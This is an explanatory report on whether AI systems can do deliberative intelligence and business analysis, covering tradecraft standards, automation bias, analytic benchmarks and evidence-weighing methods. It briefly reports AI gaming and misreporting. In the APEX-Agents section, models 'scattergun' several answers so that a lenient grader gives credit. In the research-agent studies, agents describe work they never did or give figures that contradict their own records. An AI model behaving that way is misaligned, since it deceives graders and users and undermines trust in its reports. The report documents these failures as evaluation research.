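# The limits of AI systems in complex analysis and in work with human analysts

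## What is deliberative analysis, and why was it thought to be beyond machine learning?

Deliberative analysis is slow, reasoned work on a question that has no quick answer. It requires framing the question, weighing incomplete and often contradictory evidence, comparing explanations, and stating how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Professional analysts do this to turn information into a judgement for someone who must make a decision, such as a minister, a police commander, a fund manager or the board of a company that has hired consultants.

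Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Until a few years ago, its role in this work was mostly limited to peripheral tasks such as sorting images and transcribing speech. AI systems now draft whole reports, and intelligence agency leaders want them in use soon. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, is writing a policy framework and standards to speed adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argues his agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. The quality of the systems' work and the judgement of the people who use them do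 not always improve together.

Intelligence is a convenient place to start, because the US agencies have published both the stages of the work and the standards for it.

### One question, six stages

Suppose that satellite images show more military aircraft than usual at several bases near a border. Does the build-up mean a surprise attack? Zigfried Hampel-Arias and John Speed Meyers, two data scientists at IQT Labs, posed this question in their Defense One essay *What AI Can and Cannot Do for the Intelligence Community* (2021). Very little of the work of answering it concerns aircraft.

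Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle. Robert Glass and Philip Davidson introduced the term in a 1948 book for military commanders, and the US agencies' guide, *How the IC Works*, now lists six steps. In planning, policymakers and officials decide what they need to know. They consider whether this air force matters more this month than a missile programme elsewhere, and what the agencies already hold on it. In collection, the agencies gather information from satellites, intercepted signals, human sources and public material. In processing, people or software put the raw material into usable form by counting the aircraft, identifying their types and translating the radio traffic.

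The next step is analysis, in which the analyst considers why the aircraft are there. They may be there for an annual exercise, or because another base is repairing its runway. The government that sent them may want to frighten a neighbour, or may itself fear an attack. Each explanation leads the analyst to expect different evidence, such as munitions moving out of storage, cancelled leave, or a similar build-up at the same time last year. In dissemination, the finished judgement goes to the people who must act on it, in words they will not misread. Evaluation means checking whether the product was relevant, accurate, timely and free of bias. The agencies treat it as continuous, although it is last on the list.

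Processing mostly requires recognition. A trained person can identify an aircraft type at a glance from its wings and fuselage. Planning, dissemination and evaluation require deliberation, because a question such as whether an air force merits a satellite's time can't be answered at a glance. Analysis requires both. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues asked six experienced defence intelligence analysts to describe a memorable task from start to finish. The analysts began with a customer's question or something odd they had noticed. They used intuition to form a provisional explanation, followed lines of inquiry to test it, and debated the results with colleagues. Only then did they make a claim, which could be traced back to its sources. The process was not linear, and a new event could restart it at any point. The sample was small and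 one researcher did all the coding, but the analysts came from quite different specialisms and their accounts agreed on the main steps. They also relied on quick recognition throughout this slower work, and could spot something unusual because they had read enough routine reporting to know what was normal.

### What a good answer must contain

US analysts also have written rules for the result. Congress required standards of "proper analytic tradecraft" in its intelligence reform act of 2004. ODNI first issued them in 2007 and, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary, approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023. The rules form Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. Under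 these, an analytic report should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements;
3. keep the underlying information apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
5. be relevant to its readers and address what the findings imply for them;
6. argue clearly and logically, acknowledging significant contrary information;
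7. explain how its judgements have changed, or stayed the same, since earlier reports;
8. make accurate judgements, without ducking hard ones to avoid being wrong;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The second standard is stricter than it looks, because an analyst who gives a likelihood has to take the words from a fixed scale.

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
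| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst can judge an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one source. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

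For the aircraft question, the report has to say more than "an attack is unlikely." It has to name the rival explanations, identify the assumption its conclusion most depends on (perhaps that the exercise calendar is genuine), and list the indicators that would change the analyst's mind. A reviewer can look for nearly all of this in the document, though checking the sourcing means going back to the sources. Accuracy is harder to judge, because a report can show every sign of good tradecraft and still be wrong, and often nobody can tell until the outcome is known.

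### The 2021 hypothesis

Hampel-Arias and Meyers proposed, as "a hypothesis for debate", that machine learning would help with collection, processing and analysis, which are half of the intelligence cycle, but would struggle with planning, dissemination and evaluation. They meant deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It was already good at finding aircraft and buildings in satellite images, and at transcription and translation.

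The theory behind the hypothesis came from a passage in *Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. They wrote that deep learning could do most tasks that consist of mapping one vector to another and that a person can do quickly and easily, given a large enough model and a large enough set of examples that people had labelled with the right answers. A vector is a list of numbers. For example, a model that identifies aircraft maps the pixels of a photograph to a set of scores for "fighter", "bomber" and "airliner". Tasks that could not be described as mapping one vector to another, or that a person would need time to think about, remained out of reach "for now".

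Hampel-Arias and Meyers also used the terms of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasts quick, intuitive thought with slow, effortful thought. Spotting an aircraft is fast thinking. Slow thinking includes deciding whether to buy a particular satellite, whether to run an aircraft-detection model at all, how to report its results, and how to judge what it contributed. They called the last three decisions "effectively impossible" for the deep learning of the day. They classed analysis as fast thinking, except for its higher-level questions, such as the one about surprise attack. On that question, they pointed to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's work on Pearl Harbor and Richard Betts's on surprise attack, and warned that reading them would probably make readers doubt the question itself.

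They gave two further warnings, which applied even to fast tasks. The first was that a model is unreliable when the data it is used on differ from the data it learned from. For example, developers who train a detector only on pictures of airliners cannot expect it to identify a MiG-29 fighter. The second was that rare events are a problem, and intelligence work involves many of them. A surprise attack is both rare and unfamiliar, and a government planning one has good reason to make it look different from the last. Both warnings could still hold even if the distinction between fast and slow thinking turned out to be wrong.

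The essay presented the opposing view through a former analyst, whom it named as Zachary Tyson, who drew on the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee. Lee had written that much white-collar work consists of taking in information and making recommendations from it, "which is precisely what AI algorithms do best". If so, the analyst's place between the collectors and the policymaker was in doubt. Hampel-Arias and Meyers replied that agencies also decide what to collect, communicate the results and judge whether the effort was worth it. They argued that an algorithm's ability to recommend an amusing picture does not mean it can rank a country's intelligence priorities. They added that somebody must train and evaluate the models, so demand for analysts might not fall, and that the software turns raw data into a foundation for analysis, not a finished judgement.

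The disagreement was smaller than it appeared, because hardly anyone in this debate thought that a machine would soon do the deliberating. Zachery Tyson Brown, who made the original argument in War on the Rocks' *What Would You Say You Do Here?*, doubted the analyst's central role only "if the current model is retained". He expected AI to replace people who mainly sift data and write situation reports, but he considered making sense of it all uniquely human. Lee's claim was bolder, while an essay in Time (2019) argued more modestly that AI can beat people at routine tasks, provided each task lies in a single domain with plenty of data. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) also kept judgement under uncertainty for people, although its committee imagined software that would help generate hypotheses, search for evidence for and against them,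 and draft the report once an analyst had picked one.

The belief persisted after chatbots arrived, but in a different form. In late 2023 and early 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute held workshops with practitioners and technologists. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports that participants agreed AI would not replace analysts for now, because it lacked the "expert intuition" that links scattered pieces of information. In 2021, by contrast, intuition had been the part of analysis that machines were thought capable of. The organisers expected AI's lack of expert intuition to be temporary and urged agencies to plan for much stronger systems.

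### What changed

According to *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024), the agencies had used machine learning for years, mostly to process the output of technical collection systems and to pick out irregularities in overhead images. An aircraft detector, for example, did only one job, and people had to label thousands of pictures to train it.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the basic version of the training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and its prediction is checked against the actual next fragment, so nobody has to label the data. One such model can translate an intercept, summarise a file and argue both sides of a case, because the user sets the task in ordinary words. Formally, the model still maps one list of numbers, or vector, to another, as the 2016 textbook described. But it repeats the mapping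 for each new fragment and takes its own earlier output as part of the next input, and a long enough run of quick steps can amount to an argument. The textbook passage had treated "vector to vector" tasks and tasks that are "quick for a person" as largely the same, but repeated vector-to-vector mappings can also perform some tasks that take a person a long time.

Reasoning models take this approach further. Developers train them to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and more computing power at that stage allows more steps. Bengio, a co-author of the 2016 passage, now chairs an international scientific assessment of AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit the method with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Such models reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad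 questions in 2025 and have since proved results that had been open for decades. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, files and code. For the aircraft question, an agent could look up past exercises, run a count, revise its first explanation and write up the result.

The 2021 boundary has moved. People can now ask an AI system to draft a collection plan, write up a judgement for a minister or grade a finished report, so these tasks are no longer "effectively impossible". Whether the results are good enough to act on has to be measured, and a task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to how well an AI system will do it. Counting aircraft was supposed to be the easy part of the work, but in the same assessment Bengio and colleagues listed counting objects in an image among the tasks that were still difficult for general-purpose systems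 in early 2026.

### Four terms for how people use AI advice

An AI system's wrong answers can be as well written as its correct ones, so the analyst has to decide which to accept. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this behaviour. They distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because people may have to use a system they distrust. They prefer to define reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

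Counting how often people agree with the system will not show this. If software identifies aircraft correctly nine times in ten, an analyst who accepts every answer will be right 90% of the time. That may well be more accurate than the analyst would be alone, but the analyst will also pass on every mistake the software makes.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or alert, as when software labels transport aircraft as bombers and the analyst reports bombers. In an error of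 omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it, as when tanker aircraft arrive without an alert and the analyst never looks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes both in an experiment with medical students. When the prescribing software failed to give an alert, the students missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than students who had no such software. They also acted on false alerts. Omissions are probably harder for an analyst to guard against, because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

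Bias is only one cause of over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies motives such as saving time and reducing workload. An analyst with an hour left before a deadline may accept a draft without particularly trusting it.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust or abandon an algorithm, even one that performs better than people do. It can set in after a user has seen the algorithm make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. An analyst who stops reading the software's alerts after one false alarm will also miss the correct ones. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how people work with AI must score both whether they catch the system's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. If a test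 scored only the first, someone who rejected everything would get full marks.

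## How well do AI systems carry out long analytic assignments?

In 2026 AI models proved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which refutes the broad form of the 2021 hypothesis that deep learning could not carry out slow, many-step thought. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that it had unnerved many people in the industry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had already scored 98% in September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Solving such problems takes deliberation in the ordinary sense, because the solver has to choose an approach, follow it through and drop it when it fails.

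AI systems are easier to train and test in mathematics than in analysis, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In training, a developer can give a model thousands of problems, let it make many attempts at each, and adjust it so that the reasoning behind the accepted answers becomes more likely. No expert has to read the attempts, and test results don't depend on who marks them. The check also helps while the model is working, since the model can produce a hundred proofs and keep the one that passes. Analysts have no program that can pick the right explanation for the aircraft near the border from a hundred candidates.

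### AA-Briefcase: four projects and a large pile of files

Most analytic work is closer to the projects described in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Experts from companies such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months building its four projects, which cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each project runs over several simulated weeks with up to five tasks a week, and the benchmark has 91 tasks in all.

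For each task, the model receives an instruction and a folder of source files. The benchmark's folders hold nearly 2,000 files in total: company documents, meeting transcripts, data exports, and more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. The model searches, reads and calculates for up to 500 turns, then submits a standard business document, such as a financial model or a board presentation.

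Grading combines two methods. A rubric lists yes-or-no checks, such as whether the model found a requirement buried in the files, used the correct evidence and reached the right conclusion. Graders also compare each submission with another model's and choose the one with the better analysis and, separately, the one with the better presentation. A well-designed slide deck with a wrong figure can win on presentation and still fail a rubric check. Artificial Analysis combines these results into an Elo score, a type of rating also used to rank chess players.

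Although the projects are called "multi-week," the model does each task in a separate run and keeps nothing it wrote or learned in earlier weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model works with a large, messy file, but not whether it can work on a question for a month and revise its conclusions.

At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed more rubric checks than any other model. It met every criterion on about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

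Newer models do better. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was 158 points behind the leader with 1653. In chess, a lead of that size means winning about seven games in ten, although the comparison is loose because this score also includes the rubric. Elo ranks models only against one another, so a model could lead by a wide margin and still get something wrong in nearly every task. The 3% figure describes a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and the newer ratings can't be converted into a comparable percentage.

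### From missed files to missed connections

The errors change as models improve. In the June results, weaker models most often overlooked relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. Stronger models usually found the files and produced a presentable document, but left out part of what the task required. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that these models "fail more quietly", missing details that can be found only by combining several sources.

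In the aircraft case, suppose a maintenance notice says repairs will close a neighbouring base's runway in March. A later email postpones the work to May, and a spreadsheet shows the extra aircraft arriving in April. Each document is easy to read, but only someone who combines them will see that the runway repairs cannot explain the build-up, and a report that missed this would still look complete.

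Artificial Analysis measured the effect of combining sources by working out the fewest files a model had to read to pass each check. Its top tier of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates dropped more. Combining sources is clearly part of the difficulty, but not all of it, because the top tier also failed nearly half the checks that needed only the instructions. Wrong or unfinished analysis was common at every level.

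### How strict is all-or-nothing grading?

A model can pass most individual checks and still get very few tasks fully correct. If it passes each check independently with probability *p*, it gets a task with *n* checks fully correct with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 90%, that probability is 66% for a task with four checks, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. A score of 3% fully correct could therefore come from a capable assistant whose work needs correcting, which passes 84% of checks on tasks with twenty of them, or from a model that fails half its checks on tasks with five.

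Real checks are not independent of one another, as the APEX-Agents benchmark illustrates. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, built it for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI. Teams of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, with one person playing the client, and produced an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that they expected to take a professional one to two hours each. Each task has four criteria on average, all of them essential.

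In January 2026 the best agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria in an average task and completed 24.0% of tasks by meeting every criterion. If every task had four independent criteria, that average would imply a completion rate of about 2%. The actual rate was higher partly because 92 tasks had a single criterion, and partly because the agent often met either all of a task's criteria or none. It met all of them in nearly a quarter of its runs and none in about 40%. Strict grading lowered the score, but the larger problem was that the agent got nothing right on many tasks.

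The agents were also inconsistent. Each agent tried each task eight times. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but no agent solved more than 13.4% on all eight attempts. One success in eight would be enough if a proof checker could identify it, but an analyst who asks only once may get a failed attempt and has no answer key to check it against.

### How fast are the scores rising?

APEX-Agents scores have risen quickly. By June 2026 the top score was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%.

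The rise from 24% to 84% overstates the progress, because Mercor changed the test in between. In July its researchers noticed that models were gaining points by giving several answers to a question that had only one, because the grader checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the output. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". It resembles the avoidance of hard judgements that American tradecraft standards forbid. In September Mercor issued a version with 80 tasks per profession, clearer source files and a grader that gives no credit for a scattered answer. The clearer files raised scores overall. When this version was released, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%. The rise from there to 84.2% in under three months is still steep, and it is better evidence of progress because both scores come from the revised test.

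Consistency has also improved, though it remains well behind. In September the most reliable model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Bennett and colleagues found that on some tasks a model would search the project's messages in one run and learn which convention the firm used, but not search them in another.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), by researchers at Databricks AI Research, part of the data company Databricks, tests AI systems with 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins, totaling 89,000 pages. Each question has one short, correct answer. Finding it may mean locating tables published decades apart, noticing that the units changed, and using a figure that the Treasury revised in a later issue. In March 2026, leading models correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. Agents given the bulletins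 averaged 34.1%, and none reached 50%. Those models are now several releases old. Some of the difficulty came from reading scanned pages. Scores rose by about a sixth when the researchers converted the documents into structured text beforehand.

| | AA-Briefcase | APEX-Agents | OfficeQA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 91 | 480, now 240 | 133 |
| Typical output | Report, spreadsheet or presentation | Mostly a short message | One answer |
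| Material | Hundreds of files per task | 166 files per project on average | 89,000 pages |
| Early result | 3% fully correct (best model, June 2026) | 24.0% fully correct (best model, January 2026) | 34.1% correct (average, March 2026) |
| Latest result | 1811 Elo points (December 2026) | 84.2% fully correct (November 2026) | No later score |

The kind of output required probably explains much of the spread in scores. In the original APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks needed only a message in reply, sometimes a single ratio to two decimal places. Mercor also runs a test built by lawyers with the legal AI company Harvey, in which models must produce finished memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score on that test, 27.4%, compared with its 82.4% on APEX-Agents. When Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the Harvey test earlier in the year, the best model met every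 criterion on 14.2% of the tasks.

### How would people do?

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would score. The AA-Briefcase launch article gives no human result. For APEX-Agents, experts who had not written the tasks did 96 of them from scratch to confirm that they were possible and to measure how long they took (1.37 hours on average). Vidgen and colleagues do not report how the experts' answers would have scored.

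Two similar benchmarks do have human scores. In *AGORA* (2026), a test of questions about collections of workplace documents, graduate researchers correctly answered 82.5% of a 40-question sample, compared with 60.0% for the strongest model. They had the same search tool as the models, and the questions required careful reading and arithmetic more than specialist knowledge. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), people correctly answered 78.6% of questions about Word files, 68.3% about PowerPoint files and 45.9% about Excel files. One person answered each question, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that careful people make many mistakes on this sort of work, and someone who gets four checks in five right would also produce very few perfect reports on a twenty-point rubric. The 3% on AA-Briefcase is therefore evidence that the June models' work needed review, but not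 that a consultant working alone would have scored near 100%.

A fairer comparison uses a professional's finished work as the standard. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has human judges decide whether an agent's work on freelance projects is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Models of the same generation almost never satisfied a full AA-Briefcase rubric.

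### Is there a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but object that most evidence of progress comes from the easily verified tasks.

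Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which introduced a method called shadow evaluations. The team, which included Kapoor, took two good unpublished papers, gave an agent the central question of each, and asked the papers' authors to grade what it wrote. These graders knew the questions far better than an overworked peer reviewer would. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. According to a Nature Portfolio report republished by Huxiu as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper.

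The agent did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. An intelligence supervisor would recognise most of its faults. It settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when its method stopped working. It also reviewed its own drafts too leniently and narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little, even though it had much of its time and computing credit left.

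A larger test, described in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), had similar results. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied research directions from their own unpublished work and the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, which strict grading might partly explain. But 114 papers also failed an integrity check, which strict grading can't explain. Most often, they failed because they described work that the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

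These studies show that agents were weak at open-ended research in 2026. Each covers a single point in time, and the shadow evaluations cover only two papers and one system, so the studies can't show whether the gap is growing. Some researchers told Nature that a better set-up around the model would fix part of the problem, and Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with improved models and set-ups.

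The argument that the gap will not last rests on rising scores. Consulting and legal tasks have no answer key, but once experts write a rubric for them, developers can train models against it. Mercor (2026) said in a short post that training on APEX-Agents raised one open model's score from 5% to 25%. This is only a company's statement about its own product, but it fits the rapid rise on the leaderboard. Scores have also risen on the freelance projects, which people judge as a whole. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks and found that models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Nearly all the rest dated from 2024 or 2025, and they expected models to pass that mark on many of those within a year or two. Skill may also carry over from one kind of task to another. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested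 to Narayanan that models trained mostly on games, code and simulations might learn to handle areas where data is hard to collect. He agreed that this was the thing to watch for.

Whether answers can be checked is also not a reliable guide to how well agents will do. Anyone can check the answers in OfficeQA Pro, and agents still got most of them wrong in March. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. The agents could measure their progress, but this helped little because the hard part was coming up with the idea. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

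On balance, there is good evidence of a gap but not that it is growing, because AI systems are improving fast at work that experts can turn into a rubric. Rubrics are more limited for intelligence questions. A banker can write one for a valuation because he or she already knows what the valuation should be. For the aircraft near the border, an expert could turn the tradecraft standards into a rubric, and a model could learn to pass it, but nobody could write a check for whether the aircraft are there to attack.

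## Can AI systems weigh conflicting evidence and competing explanations?

Analysts can compare an explanation with its rivals, though they cannot run a program to check it. The best-known procedure for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, then takes one item of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each explanation. People tend instead to start with the explanation they favour and collect whatever supports it, although much of that material would support its rivals just as well.

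For the aircraft near the border, part of the finished matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Annual exercise | Runway repairs elsewhere | Intimidation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More aircraft than usual | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The repairs will not start until May | No bearing | Against | No bearing | No bearing |
| Munitions are leaving storage | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
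| State television shows the aircraft | Fits | No bearing | Fits | Against |

The extra aircraft prompted the question, but they don't help the analyst choose between the four explanations, because all four predict them. The delayed repairs and the television pictures do help, because they fit some explanations better than others. Heuer told analysts to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Here that leaves the exercise and intimidation. The analyst then looks for evidence that would separate those two, and asks how the result would change if a key item, most obviously the state television pictures, turned out to be mistaken or planted.

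US and British government manuals recommend analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but the evidence that it helps people is weak. Martha Whitesmith tested it on an intelligence scenario and, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, found that it reduced neither confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs) nor the influence of the order of the evidence. Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with known probabilities. Those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps, the effect on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

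A language model could already fill in such a matrix in 2023. For *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence* (2023), Coulthart, Keller and Young gave GPT-4 Heuer's eight steps and some recent background, and asked it whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The model proposed three hypotheses, scored the evidence against each, and concluded that Russia would use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. They compared the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft. A tidy matrix is weak evidence of good judgement by either a person or a model, given ACH's record with people.

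### What the arithmetic requires

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows what the matrix leaves out. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20% before seeing the satellite images, and thinks a build-up of this size is twice as likely if the other government is planning an attack as if it is not. The revised chance is:

(0.20 × 2) / (0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.40 / 1.20 ≈ 33%

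The evidence favours an attack, raising its odds from 1:4 to 2:4, but an attack is still the less likely explanation because it was much less likely to begin with.

An allied service then sends its own report of the build-up, and the analyst doubles the odds again, to 4 to 4, or 50%. If the ally used the same satellite images, its report adds nothing and the probability should stay at 33%. Even an independent sighting would mainly confirm that the aircraft are there. To justify 50%, the analyst would need a separate sign, such as cancelled leave, that is twice as likely before an attack as at other times.

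The absence of evidence can also be informative. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 33%, and satellites would spot munitions leaving storage 80% of the time before an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. If the satellites have spotted none, the chance drops to 10%. But if cloud covered the depots, the satellites couldn't have seen munitions either way, so the chance stays at 33%. A government that wants surprise also has reason to hide its munitions so that the analyst underestimates the risk. If it hides them well enough that satellites would spot them only 30% of the time before an attack, the chance drops only to 28%.

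A system that weighs evidence well therefore has to judge whether an item helps distinguish between the explanations, whether two reports share a source, whether someone is trying to deceive it, and what evidence it should have seen by now. The matrix prompts some of these questions but involves no calculation. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* points out that when evidence fits several rival explanations, people can rate all of them too highly, so that the probabilities add up to more than 100%. ACH has no step for detecting this error.

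Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer with US special operations forces, argued in CTC Sentinel (2025) that counterterrorism analysts would gain more from learning Bayesian methods than from generative AI. One of his reasons was that language models do not quantify their uncertainty. That is partly out of date, since a user can ask for a probability and a reasoning model can easily do the calculation above. How far to trust that probability depends on the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Choosing the inputs is harder, because no formula supplies them and someone still has to judge that a build-up is "twice as likely" before an attack.

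### Connecting the reports

Weighing two reports together requires first noticing that they are related. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) tested language models on three fictional dossiers from analyst training and competitions. One dossier, Sign of the Crescent, has 41 short field reports, of which 25 concern an al-Qaeda plot to attack a ship, a train and the New York Stock Exchange, and the rest are noise. When the researchers simply gave the reports to models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models mostly summarised them and could not take in a large dossier at once.

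The team therefore added a memory they called a dynamic evidence tree. The system reads the reports in date order and condenses each into a short statement. It searches for similar statements from earlier reports, and the model discards any that are unrelated. If some remain, the model writes a hypothesis that joins them to the new statement, and the system can add later reports to that branch. At the end, the model writes up the largest tree.

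This helped most with the longest dossier, which had 111 reports. On Sign of the Crescent, the system scored 0.81 out of 1 at separating relevant reports from noise, compared with 0.65 for a standard method that groups similar texts. But on the usual definition of that score, marking every report relevant would earn about 0.76. The written accounts were also disappointing, because they mentioned a container ship bound for Boston and men whose truck had traces of radioactivity but never suggested that the ship might have a dangerous cargo.

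These results are now out of date. Yousuf and colleagues noted that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did substantially better in preliminary tests, and today's agents can search a dossier repeatedly instead of reading it once. Missed connections are still a common fault in the AA-Briefcase results, but they now occur among hundreds of files rather than 41 short reports.

The analyst must also see how the connected reports support a conclusion. Argument theorists call an argument convergent when each premise supports the conclusion by itself. Munitions movements and cancelled leave, for example, might each suggest an attack. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only together. News that a certain regiment has moved suggests an attack only if that regiment usually leads attacks. An analyst who mistakes a linked argument for a convergent one will count a single piece of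 support twice.

*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can follow the structure of an argument. Its 112,212 multiple-choice questions came from essays, debates, scientific papers and other texts whose arguments people had already diagrammed. Each question removes one or more premises or conclusions and offers five options for what is missing, so guessing would score about 20 out of 100. GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, scored roughly 50 on most structures but only 27 where one premise supports several conclusions. One of the hardest tasks was finding both premises of a convergent argument, in which each premise supports the conclusion independently. GPT-4o scored 32 on this task, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 42.

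Gemechu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot understand the structure of arguments, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They scored the models against the judgments of human annotators, whose agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores also depended heavily on which wrong options were offered. GPT-4o reached 90 on chains of argument in long scientific papers, where the wrong options often came from unrelated passages and were easy to rule out. GPT-4o and o1-preview are both more than two years old, and the gain from o1-preview fits what Yousuf's team saw.

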